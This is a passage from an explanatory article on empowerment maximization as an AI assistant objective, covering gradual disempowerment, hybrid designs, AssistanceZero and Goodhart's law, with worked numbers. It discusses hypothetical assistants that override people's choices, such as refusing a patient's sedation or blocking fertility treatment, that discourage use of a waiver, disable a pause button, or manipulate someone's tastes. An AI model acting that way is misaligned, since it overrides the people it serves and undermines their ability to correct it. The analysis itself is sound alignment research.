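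This is a good reason to count assisted power. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the customer has money for coffee mainly because other people need the customer's work, so each side depends on the other. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. If AI systems replace people in most kinds of work, that reason disappears. For example, a state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less need to keep its citizens satisfied.

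Earlier tools mostly replaced narrower skills. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate. AI systems can increasingly do both. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments towards using AI even if nobody wants the overall result. When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to shape laws and public opinion.

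People might still become richer while this happens. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep their wealth but steadily lose influence over the economy, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet even basic needs. An empowerment score could rise throughout relative disempowerment, because each person can buy and order more than before.

They also argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this. The same problem can arise with assistants that each empower one user. Suppose 1,000 people each have an assistant that could take over work they now pay their neighbours to do. Taking over the work gives the user 0.5 bits of empowerment but takes 0.001 bits from each of the other 999 people. If every assistant counts only its own user's empowerment, they all take over the work, and everyone ends up about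 0.5 bits worse off. An assistant that added up everyone's bits would refuse, but only if its model included losses as small as 0.001 bits.

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That progress might not continue if, for instance, people losing their jobs voted to restrict AI while their votes still counted.

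The comparison with ordinary tools and helpers works best when people can replace the help they lose. A customer whose café closes can go to another one. Someone whose robot carpenter breaks can hire a human carpenter, as long as enough people still practice the trade.

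## Designs that limit empowerment or combine it with goals

Many of these failures happen because the assistant has nothing to weigh against the person's options. Researchers have suggested several ways to give it another aim or to limit how hard it tries to increase the person's empowerment. Few of these designs have been tested, and most need some of the information about people's goals that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

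### A small bonus on top of a task reward

Du and colleagues' copilot earned most of its reward for landing and a little for empowerment, and it hovered if the weight on empowerment was too high. At a low weight, the empowerment bonus could turn a harmful copilot into a useful one. A simulated pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of rounds when flying alone. It landed less often with a copilot that had no bonus, and much more often with one that had it.

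The right weight depends on how long the task lasts. In the earlier made-up example, a weight of 0.001 made hovering for 1,000 steps worth 10 points, while landing was worth 100. On a flight of 20,000 steps, the same weight would make hovering worth 200 points. A designer who tunes the weight in short tests could therefore get a copilot that never lands on longer flights.

The designer could instead reward the copilot only for changes in empowerment, with a bonus when empowerment rises and a penalty when it falls. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that an added reward of this kind, with suitable discounting, never changes which behaviour is best. It can only help a program learn that behaviour faster. The copilot would then have no reason to hover, but also no reason to protect the pilot's control unless doing so helped it land.

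Both versions need a task reward, so they are better suited to a game where everyone wants to land than to a household where people want different things.

### Switching when the person is stuck

Du and colleagues suggest that a robot that infers a person's goal could switch to empowerment when it has blocked the square the person wants. They leave such hybrids to future work.

Their results allow a rough estimate of when switching would save time. For a person trapped in the centre, goal inference took an average of 2.57 steps when the robot's short list of possible goals included the right one. When the right goal was missing, 55% of people reached it in 3.3 steps and the rest got stuck. Suppose those who get stuck need 13 steps in all, including the time the robot takes to notice and recover. The average with a missing goal is then about 7.7 steps, compared with 4.8 for a robot that maximizes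 empowerment from the start. Switching would therefore be faster on average only if the list included the right goal more than about 56% of the time.

The robot also has to recognize when to switch. If it switches only when no goal stands out, it can fail to switch when the person's actual goal is missing from its list, because a wrong goal may stand out. Suppose the list contains only doors A and B, and the person is walking to door C, which is next to B. If each step is four times as likely for someone heading to B as for someone heading to A, even odds become 64 to 1 in favor of B after three steps. The robot is then over 98% sure the person is heading to B, so it doesn't switch.

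Checking whether the person has stopped moving would catch this mistake, but people also stop when they have arrived or want to think. A pilot who hovers while choosing a landing site looks stuck, and a copilot that responded by maximizing empowerment would keep them in the air.

### Weighting goals by a changing estimate

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the assistant starts out ignorant of the person's goals and gradually forms beliefs about them. The plain sum over goals becomes an average:

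I = log₂ Σ w × C^ζ

Here w is the current estimate of how likely the person is to have each goal. How fast the assistant learns and forgets determines whether it behaves more like an empowerment maximizer or a goal-inferring assistant.

Suppose a wheelchair user might want to go to the library, the market, the swimming pool or a friend's house, and the assistant has to book transport before it knows which. A minibus gives them a 70% chance of reaching each of the four. A prepaid taxi to the pool is certain to get them there, but leaves only a 10% chance of reaching each of the other places. The table uses ζ = 2 and splits the remaining weight equally among the other three places. It shows the average before the logarithm is taken; the logarithm doesn't change which option the assistant chooses.

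| Estimated chance that they want the pool | Minibus score | Taxi score | Assistant books | Chance of reaching the place they want: minibus | Chance of reaching the place they want: taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.49 | 0.26 | Minibus | 70% | 33% |
| 55% | 0.49 | 0.55 | Taxi | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.90 | Taxi | 70% | 91% |

The assistant switches from the minibus to the taxi when the estimate passes about 48%. In the middle row, it books the taxi even though the minibus is more likely to get the person where they want to go, because ζ gives extra weight to a goal that is certain. An ordinary goal-inferring assistant that maximized the chance of success would wait until the estimate reached 67%, so with these numbers the hybrid acts on a weaker guess.

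The last two columns apply only if the estimate is right. If the person actually wants to go to the library, the taxi cuts their chance of getting there from 70% to 10%. A wrong estimate therefore causes the kind of harm that a goal-agnostic assistant was meant to avoid.

Forgetting limits how long the damage lasts. Suppose the person went to the pool for a course of physiotherapy that has now ended, and the estimate is 90%. If the assistant moves the estimate a tenth of the way back towards 25% each day, the assistant takes ten days to return to the minibus. The delay could be much longer if the person goes to the pool in the meantime because it is the only place they can reliably reach. The assistant would count each visit as further evidence that they like swimming.

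### Keeping power above a baseline

An assistant can also pursue some other aim on condition that people's power doesn't fall too far. For this it needs a measure of power over time. Heitzig and Potham use

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

where P is the combined power of everyone on the list at each moment, γ is the assistant's discount factor and t counts the steps from now. The formula adds up a penalty for lack of power at every step, and E averages over the futures that might happen.

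The parameter η (eta) sets how strongly the assistant prefers steady power to fluctuating power. With η = 1 and no discounting, two years at 4 bits have a total penalty of 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.125. One year at 2 bits and another at 6 have a total penalty of 1/4 + 1/64 ≈ 0.27, although both cases add up to 8 bits.

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how strongly the assistant avoids risk. Suppose one plan has a guaranteed penalty of 1, and another has an even chance of a penalty of 0.1 or 1.8. With ρ = 1, the risky plan is slightly better because its average penalty is 0.95. With ρ = 2, the assistant averages the squared penalties, which gives 1 for the safe plan and about 1.6 for the risky one, so it prefers the safe plan.

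Heitzig and Potham mention two possible limits: L must never decrease, or it must never fall below its starting value. They also describe a more detailed rule that permits an action only if the expected penalty afterwards is no greater than it would be if today's power continued forever. Within that limit, the assistant would infer the goals of whoever it is currently working for and help achieve them.

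Limiting how much empowerment an assistant is rewarded for removes some of the incentives that lead to failures. An assistant that has reached the limit gains nothing by adding more options, so it has no reason to install a lamp with 256 colours instead of helping someone leave the room.

However, Heitzig and Potham warn that the limit may be impossible to meet. Suppose an illness will reduce the ways someone can spend their time from eight to four, or to six with the best possible help. With η and ρ at 1 and a yearly discount factor of 0.9, keeping all eight options would give a total penalty of 1.25. Even with the best help, the penalty is 1.67, so the rule forbids every action, including doing nothing. The assistant then needs a fallback. If it chooses whatever breaks the rule least, it becomes an empowerment maximizer again, just when the person is ill and may care more about comfort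 than about options.

A different baseline avoids this but changes what the limit protects.

| Baseline | Options the assistant must preserve | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The person's power today | 8 | No plan is allowed |
| The most power they could have with help | 6 | The assistant has to maximize their power |
| The power they would have without the assistant | 4 | The assistant may do nothing and let them lose four options |

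An assistant can always meet the last baseline by not intervening, but the baseline can still stop it from helping with a choice people have made freely. If the couple who want a baby could conceive without help, the assistant may support them, since they would lose their holiday options anyway. If they need the assistant to book fertility treatment, the booking would reduce their power, so the limit forbids it.

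Updating the baseline every day also means the assistant has no duty to restore power the person has lost, because the lower level becomes the new standard. Gains raise the standard too, so an assistant that lent someone a powered wheelchair for a week would break the rule by taking it back. A far-sighted assistant might therefore not lend it.

Finally, L covers everyone on the list together, so an assistant could meet the limit while taking power from one person if others gained enough. A separate limit for each person would prevent this, but each added limit makes it more likely that no action satisfies them all.

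### Choosing by degrees

Soft maximization leaves the objective as it is and weakens the pursuit of it. Under Heitzig and Potham's policy, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

2^(β_r × Q)

where Q is the long-term score the assistant expects after that action, in bits. β_r works like the β of a Boltzmann-rational person. The table shows how often the assistant would take the worse of two actions.

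| Difference between the two scores | β_r = 1 | β_r = 5 | β_r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 48% | 41% | 20% |
| 1 bit | 33% | 3% | About 1 in a million |
| 3 bits | 11% | About 1 in 33,000 | Practically never |

A low β_r leads the assistant to take more actions that it correctly expects to reduce people's power, but a high β_r makes it rely more on its scores, which may be wrong because the world model has errors or the measure leaves out some aspect of power. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham add that some randomness lets the assistant explore and improve its model.

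The protection against wrong scores is limited. If a harmful action scores 1 bit higher than a harmless one, an assistant with β_r = 5 takes it 97% of the time. Lowering β_r to 1 reduces this to 67%, but the assistant then also picks the worse action a third of the time when its scores are right and differ by 1 bit.

Every action has some chance of being chosen unless its score is infinitely bad, and the risk grows with the number of decisions. If the chance of a bad action is 1 in 33,000 per decision, an assistant that makes 100,000 such decisions has about a 95% chance of taking it at least once. The risk also grows with the number of bad actions available. If an assistant with β_r = 5 can choose between one good action and 100 others that are each 1 bit worse, it picks one of the worse ones 76% of the time.

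A designer could remove the most dangerous actions first and let the assistant choose softly among the rest. But the designer would have to decide which actions to remove, and a limit based on L would inherit any errors in the scores.

### Letting the person overrule it

The examples of sedation, parenthood and a dangerous climb all raise the same objection, that people should be able to tell the assistant to disregard their empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's proposal doesn't give them that option. Its closest features are confirmation requests and the pause button, but the assistant asks for confirmation or allows a pause only when doing so improves its score.

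If an assistant treats a waiver of its objective as just another event in its plans, it has a reason to discourage people from using the waiver, because a patient who waives the objective and asks for sedation lowers its score. A designer could instead make the assistant plan as if nobody would ever use the waiver. The assistant would then have no reason to prevent its use, but also no reason to repair the waiver button if it broke.

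The assistant would also need to know how much a waiver covers. Someone who says "let me spend the money" may mean the price of tonight's dinner or all their savings, and the assistant would need some understanding of what they want to tell which. They can't waive the interests of bystanders, so a waiver could remove only their own power from the calculation.

Temptation also remains a problem, because a lock on savings doesn't prevent impulsive spending if the saver can cancel it at any moment. A one-day waiting period would outlast most cravings, but it would leave a patient with two weeks to live in pain for a day after they had asked for it to end. The delay probably has to differ between decisions, and somebody has to set it.

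### What Heitzig and Potham have tested

In a 2025 experiment by Heitzig and Potham, a robot on a grid learned to fetch a key and unlock a door for one simulated person. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the person would try to reach each square, assuming they expected the worst from the robot. In the second phase, the robot learned its own behaviour, using ζ = 2, discount factors of 0.99 and a β_r that rose from 1 to 5.

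The result shows that a robot can find a useful multi-step sequence without guessing the goal. It is weak evidence for this particular design, because opening the door would raise almost any measure of what the person can do. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the robot shares power between people. Heitzig and Potham also didn't compare soft with full maximization, and they were unsure whether the second phase of training would settle on a stable answer in larger worlds.

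Their 2026 paper announces a follow-up with methods for larger worlds, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which Heitzig co-wrote, consists of theory and small simulations. It does not claim that channel capacity, goal-attainment power or their own information measure is a safe objective by itself. It also warns that a robot maximizing goal-attainment power can game the choice of goals on its list, and leaves the fix to another paper.

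Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do offer a way to monitor assistants already in use. From records of what happened, a designer calculates p, how often people reached the goal they were pursuing, and q, how often an outcome would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. The formula

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

then gives a minimum for how much the outcomes reveal about people's goals. With four goals and one satisfied each time, q is 25%. If people succeed 80% of the time, the minimum is 0.96 bits, and if they do no better than chance it is 0.

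To use this as a limit, a designer would also have to check p. If people never reached their goals, the formula would still give 0.42 bits, because consistent failure also gives some information about what they wanted. The designer also has to find out which goal each person was pursuing, but can do so afterwards, and the assistant doesn't need this information.

### AssistanceZero and 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

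In a rival approach, called an assistance game, the AI helps a person reach a goal while uncertain what that goal is. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a world based on the video game Minecraft. Their game had over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds one of ten types of block (one of them is air). The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. At each step, the assistant does the following:

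1. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and estimates which type of block belongs at each position.
2. The same network predicts what the person will do next.
3. A search program uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions.
4. The assistant acts on the results, and revises its estimates after the person's next move.

If the assistant is 70% sure that a brick belongs somewhere, placing it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is 40% sure, placing the brick loses 0.2 points on average, so it does better to wait or work elsewhere. It can dig a foundation when it knows little about the house and leave the decoration until it knows more.

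A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this shortcut could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

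The assistant also needed a realistic model of a human. Models that maximized the reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The researchers recorded five people building houses, trained a program to imitate them and combined it with planning to produce a model that completed 26% in the same time. The table shows how different assistants did when they worked with this human model.

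| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action, like autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house alone and with three helpers, in random order after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

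This assistant has no reason to keep a house unfinished so that more designs remain possible. It estimates each block separately, so it can also represent houses outside a predefined list, and it was tested on houses it hadn't seen in training. But it learned what is plausible from other houses, so it might add unwanted walls when a player wants to build a ship. Every goal in the game is also a finished building, so an assistant with a perfect score for helping would still take away some of the pleasure of a player who enjoys placing the blocks themselves.

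Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one that maximizes empowerment, so their experiment can't show which approach helps people more. The two approaches could also work together, since the limit based on L is meant for an assistant that infers goals. Nobody seems to have tested that combination.

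## Does an objective without goals escape Goodhart's law?

Most of the designs that limit empowerment do so by giving the assistant some information about goals. Jacob Cannell thinks an AI that plans far ahead needs very little of it. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that Goodhart's law hardly threatens empowerment, because strong optimization should make it a better proxy, not a worse one. The argument has four premises:

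1. Nearly every long-term goal calls for the same means. A 20-year-old might become a surgeon, a sailor or a novelist, but health, savings and education will help in any case.
2. The further ahead someone plans, the more the best plans for different goals resemble one another. Cannell argues that as the discount factor approaches 1, the plan that gains the most power becomes the best plan for almost any goal.
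3. Human values are complicated and change over time, so a learned model of them gets less accurate the further ahead it has to predict. Power stays useful whatever people come to value.
4. Any powerful AI will need to estimate its own power well and to understand other minds. An AI that serves people can do the same calculation for them.

If all this is right, a more capable AI will measure empowerment better and plan further ahead, and both will bring it closer to what people want.

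Cannell makes concessions about short-term values and people who want to die, and he also agrees that maximizing one person's empowerment could be "a tragic failure" because people care about each other. As one remedy, he suggests empowering humanity as a whole, but this leaves open how to combine different people's power. He accepts that an AI serving a small, fixed group might try to stop its members from having children.

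The first two premises are plausible for the early part of a plan. Cannell himself expects selfish and altruistic AIs to behave alike at first and diverge later, and people with different goals do the same. The surgeon, the sailor and the novelist may all save money at 20, but at 40 the sailor wants to buy a boat. An AI that maximizes only empowerment has no reason to help with the purchase.

Planning further ahead can simply postpone the purchase. If savings grow by 5% a year and the sailor values next year's spending at 99% of this year's, each year of waiting makes the eventual purchase worth about 4% more. Ignoring old age, the sailor always gains by waiting another year to buy the boat. Plans for different goals then agree only because none of them ever reaches its goal.

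Searching harder is also different from looking further ahead. One commenter imagines an AI that forces someone to sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different universe, so the person has enormous channel capacity but no way to pick a good one. A weak AI probably wouldn't find this plan.

Cannell plays down the values that have least to do with power, calling them the most likely to change. Steve Byrnes objects that these values also determine what a good future would contain, so people care a great deal about how they change.

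### What the theorem guarantees

Cannell's side gets some support from the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that relates effective empowerment, E, to average reward, J. Rearranged, it sets a minimum for J:

J ≥ (e / β) × √E

In the proof, J lies between 0 and 1, and E is measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. For someone with a β of 2.5, an E of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.54.

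Besides evenly spread rewards and a very long horizon, the theorem assumes that the person can reach every state, given unlimited time.

The proof concerns outcomes so far in the future that a single action no longer affects them directly. The action still gives information about where the person will end up, because both depend on what the person wants. Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the information that the person's actions give about what they want. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions give this information only if some actions are worth more to them than others, so high effective empowerment means that the person can get at least some reward.

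This reasoning fails when a choice is permanent, because the far future then depends on what the person does now. Landing a spacecraft, having a child and accepting sedation until death are examples. Myers and colleagues also note that if people value some states more often than others, the objective generally needs a correction that favours those states. To make that correction, a designer would have to know what people tend to want.

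Even where the assumptions hold, J is an average over many possible people, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the particular person using the assistant. It also doesn't show that maximizing E maximizes J. For people with a β of 2.5, one assistant could produce an E of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.55, and another an E of 0.09 and an average reward of 0.9. Both results satisfy the theorem, but maximizing E would favor the first assistant, even though its average reward is lower. The guarantee is also weaker for people who choose more reliably. With a β of 10, an E of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of only 0.14.

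### Eight goals or two

Goal-attainment power sums over the goals a person might have, so it can also obscure how a plan affects someone with a particular goal. Suppose a person might have any of eight goals. One plan gives them a 50% chance of reaching whichever goal they have. Another guarantees two of the goals and makes the other six impossible. With ζ = 2, the sums are 8 × 0.5² = 2 and 2 × 1² = 2, so both plans score 1 bit.

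| | Eight goals at 50% | Two goals at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-attainment power | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average success if all eight goals are equally likely | 50% | 25% |
| Success for a person whose goal is one of the two | 50% | 100% |
| Success for a person with one of the other six goals | 50% | 0% |

Someone who knew only that the eight goals were equally likely would choose the first plan, but a person whose goal is one of the two would choose the second. The assistant has no preference because the plans' scores are equal, and measuring more precisely wouldn't help because both scores are already exact. The designer could break the tie by changing ζ, but the assistant still wouldn't know which goal the person has. At ζ = 1.5, the first plan scores 1.5 bits and the second scores 1. At ζ = 3, the first scores 0 bits and the second scores 1.

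### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize. Maximizing empowerment can produce all four:

- **Regressional** (the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores tend to contain the most error): an assistant that picks the best-scoring menu will tend to pick one whose benefit it has overestimated.
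- **Extremal** (the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values): the lunar-lander copilot steadied the craft when the weight on empowerment was low and hovered when it was high.
- **Causal** (the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal): people with more options often do better, but a lamp with 256 colours doesn't get anyone out of a room.
- **Adversarial** (someone or something manipulates the proxy): the assistant in the canteen raises a person's effective empowerment by making them doubt their taste for soup.

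In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the proxy, because their models weren't capable enough to do this. They warn that their results may not carry over to models that are. The same caution applies to most tests of empowerment so far, which used small worlds and fairly weak assistants.

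The harm from optimizing a proxy depends partly on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a proxy as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge benefits, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scores.

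Empowerment seems prone to huge errors. For example, an assistant might compare possible changes to a home. Most would add a bit or two of useful control, but one in 100,000 is a smart bulb that adds 24 bits of control over colour. If the assistant compares ten changes, it will almost certainly pick a useful one. If it compares a million, about ten will be bulbs, and these will rank highest.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can predict when a proxy will start to do harm, because that would require a formula for the true goal. It concludes that developers should limit how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI. Soft maximization is one such limit, but a designer who uses it still doesn't know how much optimization is safe. The paper's claim that harmful errors are the likely default is plausible, but the mathematical results cover only particular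 kinds of error.

### Rewarding the means

Cannell argues that power is a means to almost every end, but maximizing human empowerment might fail for that same reason. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly can stop an agent from ever using it.

Their example has three states: a common state, a means and an end. With illustrative numbers, it works like this:

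1. An agent in the common state can try to reach the means, and succeeds 1% of the time.
2. Each step at the means costs 1 point. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
3. Reaching the end earns 100 points and returns the agent to the common state.

An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 points a step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the agent 5 points for each step at the means, instead of taking away 1. Moving on earns only about 1.03 points a step by this false score, so the agent stays at the means forever. It loses 1 real point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

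Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small confusion of means and ends has this effect if the end carries a large enough reward and the agent can reach it only rarely. Their agent maximizes its average score over an unlimited future, so short-sightedness isn't the cause. This weakens Cannell's reply that the copilot hovered only because the game was short, since looking further ahead doesn't help if the score favours waiting.

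They also describe a program that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Hovering fits the two conditions that Marklund and colleagues identify, although they don't discuss empowerment. A pilot can land only once per flight, while the copilot can collect its bonus at every step in the air.

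### What happens to the things a score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose objective includes only some of the things a person values. Resources in their model are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce some of these things to increase others. They prove that if the robot keeps optimizing until the world settles into a final state, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If something omitted were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little more to increase something the objective includes.

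One example is a website whose designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the wellbeing of its community. They optimize only the first two because those are easier to measure. Total value rises at first and then falls sharply. The same happens if they optimize any other pair.

The losses have no limit if two further conditions hold. The first, compactness, means roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any given level. The second is that something the objective omits can get bad enough.

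The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. We can adapt his example, which uses happiness and beauty, to control and comfort. A person values the sum of the two, neither can fall below 0, and resources require that

2^control + 2^comfort ≤ 20

The best result is about 3.32 each of control and comfort, for a total of 6.64. An assistant that maximizes only control ends with 4.25 of control and no comfort.

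| Control and comfort at the start | Total at the start | Total after maximizing control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

Compactness holds in both rows, but the person in the second row ends up slightly better off because comfort can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −10, the assistant would accept that for another 0.07 of control, and the total would be about −5.7. Compactness alone therefore doesn't guarantee harm. It also isn't necessary for a proxy to fail, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still fail on such a view.

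Neth proposes two other conditions. Under minimal balance, the best possible world has more than the minimum of at least one thing the proxy omits, so maximizing the proxy can't produce that world. Actual balance, a stronger condition, requires that the person already has more than the minimum of some omitted thing, and that losing all of it would leave them worse off than today, whatever they gained in return. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

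These results apply only partly to empowerment. They assume that the assistant can keep sacrificing what its objective omits, such as a patient's comfort, to give the patient more control. But relieving severe pain can also increase the patient's control, so comfort doesn't fall to its minimum. The assistant still refuses sedation, because sedation would reduce that control.

Actual balance is plausible for someone with a comfortable, sociable life, who would be worse off without any comfort or company, however many options they gained. It doesn't hold for a person trapped behind blocks if almost any way out would be better than staying, which helps explain why empowerment did well in Du and colleagues' grid. Neth also stresses that the results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins, so an assistant that stops early might do only good.

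Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping whatever the objective omits unchanged, or letting the person revise the objective regularly. Neth replies that both usually require measuring the things that were too hard to measure. A more modest approach is to stop the AI when life seems to be getting worse, though people may not notice this in time. This approach also requires an AI that lets people stop it, and an empowerment maximizer might disable its pause button. Besides, someone who says life is getting worse is telling the assistant something about what they want.

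### What better measurement would fix

An objective without goals keeps an assistant from optimizing a wrong guess about what a particular person wants. But it doesn't escape Goodhart's law, because the designer still has to choose what counts as control, how far ahead to look and whose control to include. Strong optimization can exploit any of these choices.

In the table, a perfect measurement means the assistant calculates its chosen score exactly. A better human model means it also knows what people can do and how they choose, but not what they value.

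| Failure | Would a perfect measurement remove it? | Would a better human model remove it? | What the score still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot that prefers gusty air | Yes | Not needed | Nothing |
| Broken lift that the assistant doesn't repair for a wheelchair user | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Menu that is too long for its user | No | Yes, with goal-attainment power | Which items the user would like |
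| Helper that blocks a corridor | Only if it looks far enough ahead and the leader can come back | No | The leader wants the apple |
| Copilot that hovers | No | No | The pilot wants to land |
| Coding assistant that writes a predictable security flaw | No | Partly, by learning this user's habits | The user wants safe code |
| Assistant that unsettles someone's tastes | No | No | People care how their tastes change |
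| Lamp instead of a door | No | No | Some results matter more than others |
| Savings lock that the assistant never offers | No | Partly, by predicting lapses | Some people want protection from temptation |
| Couple kept from having a child | No | No | They want a child more than holidays |
| Patient refused sedation, or climber kept from a peak | No | No | Relief and experience |
| Dangerous capability given to a user | No | Partly, by predicting its use | Other people's safety, unless they count |
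| Bystander trapped behind a door | No | No | The bystander, unless they count |
| Owner who comes to depend on a robot carpenter | No | Partly, by knowing what the owner can do alone | The owner may want to manage without it |

Better knowledge can even make some failures worse. For example, an assistant that predicts exactly how the canteen regular will react can choose the remark most likely to make them stop wanting soup.
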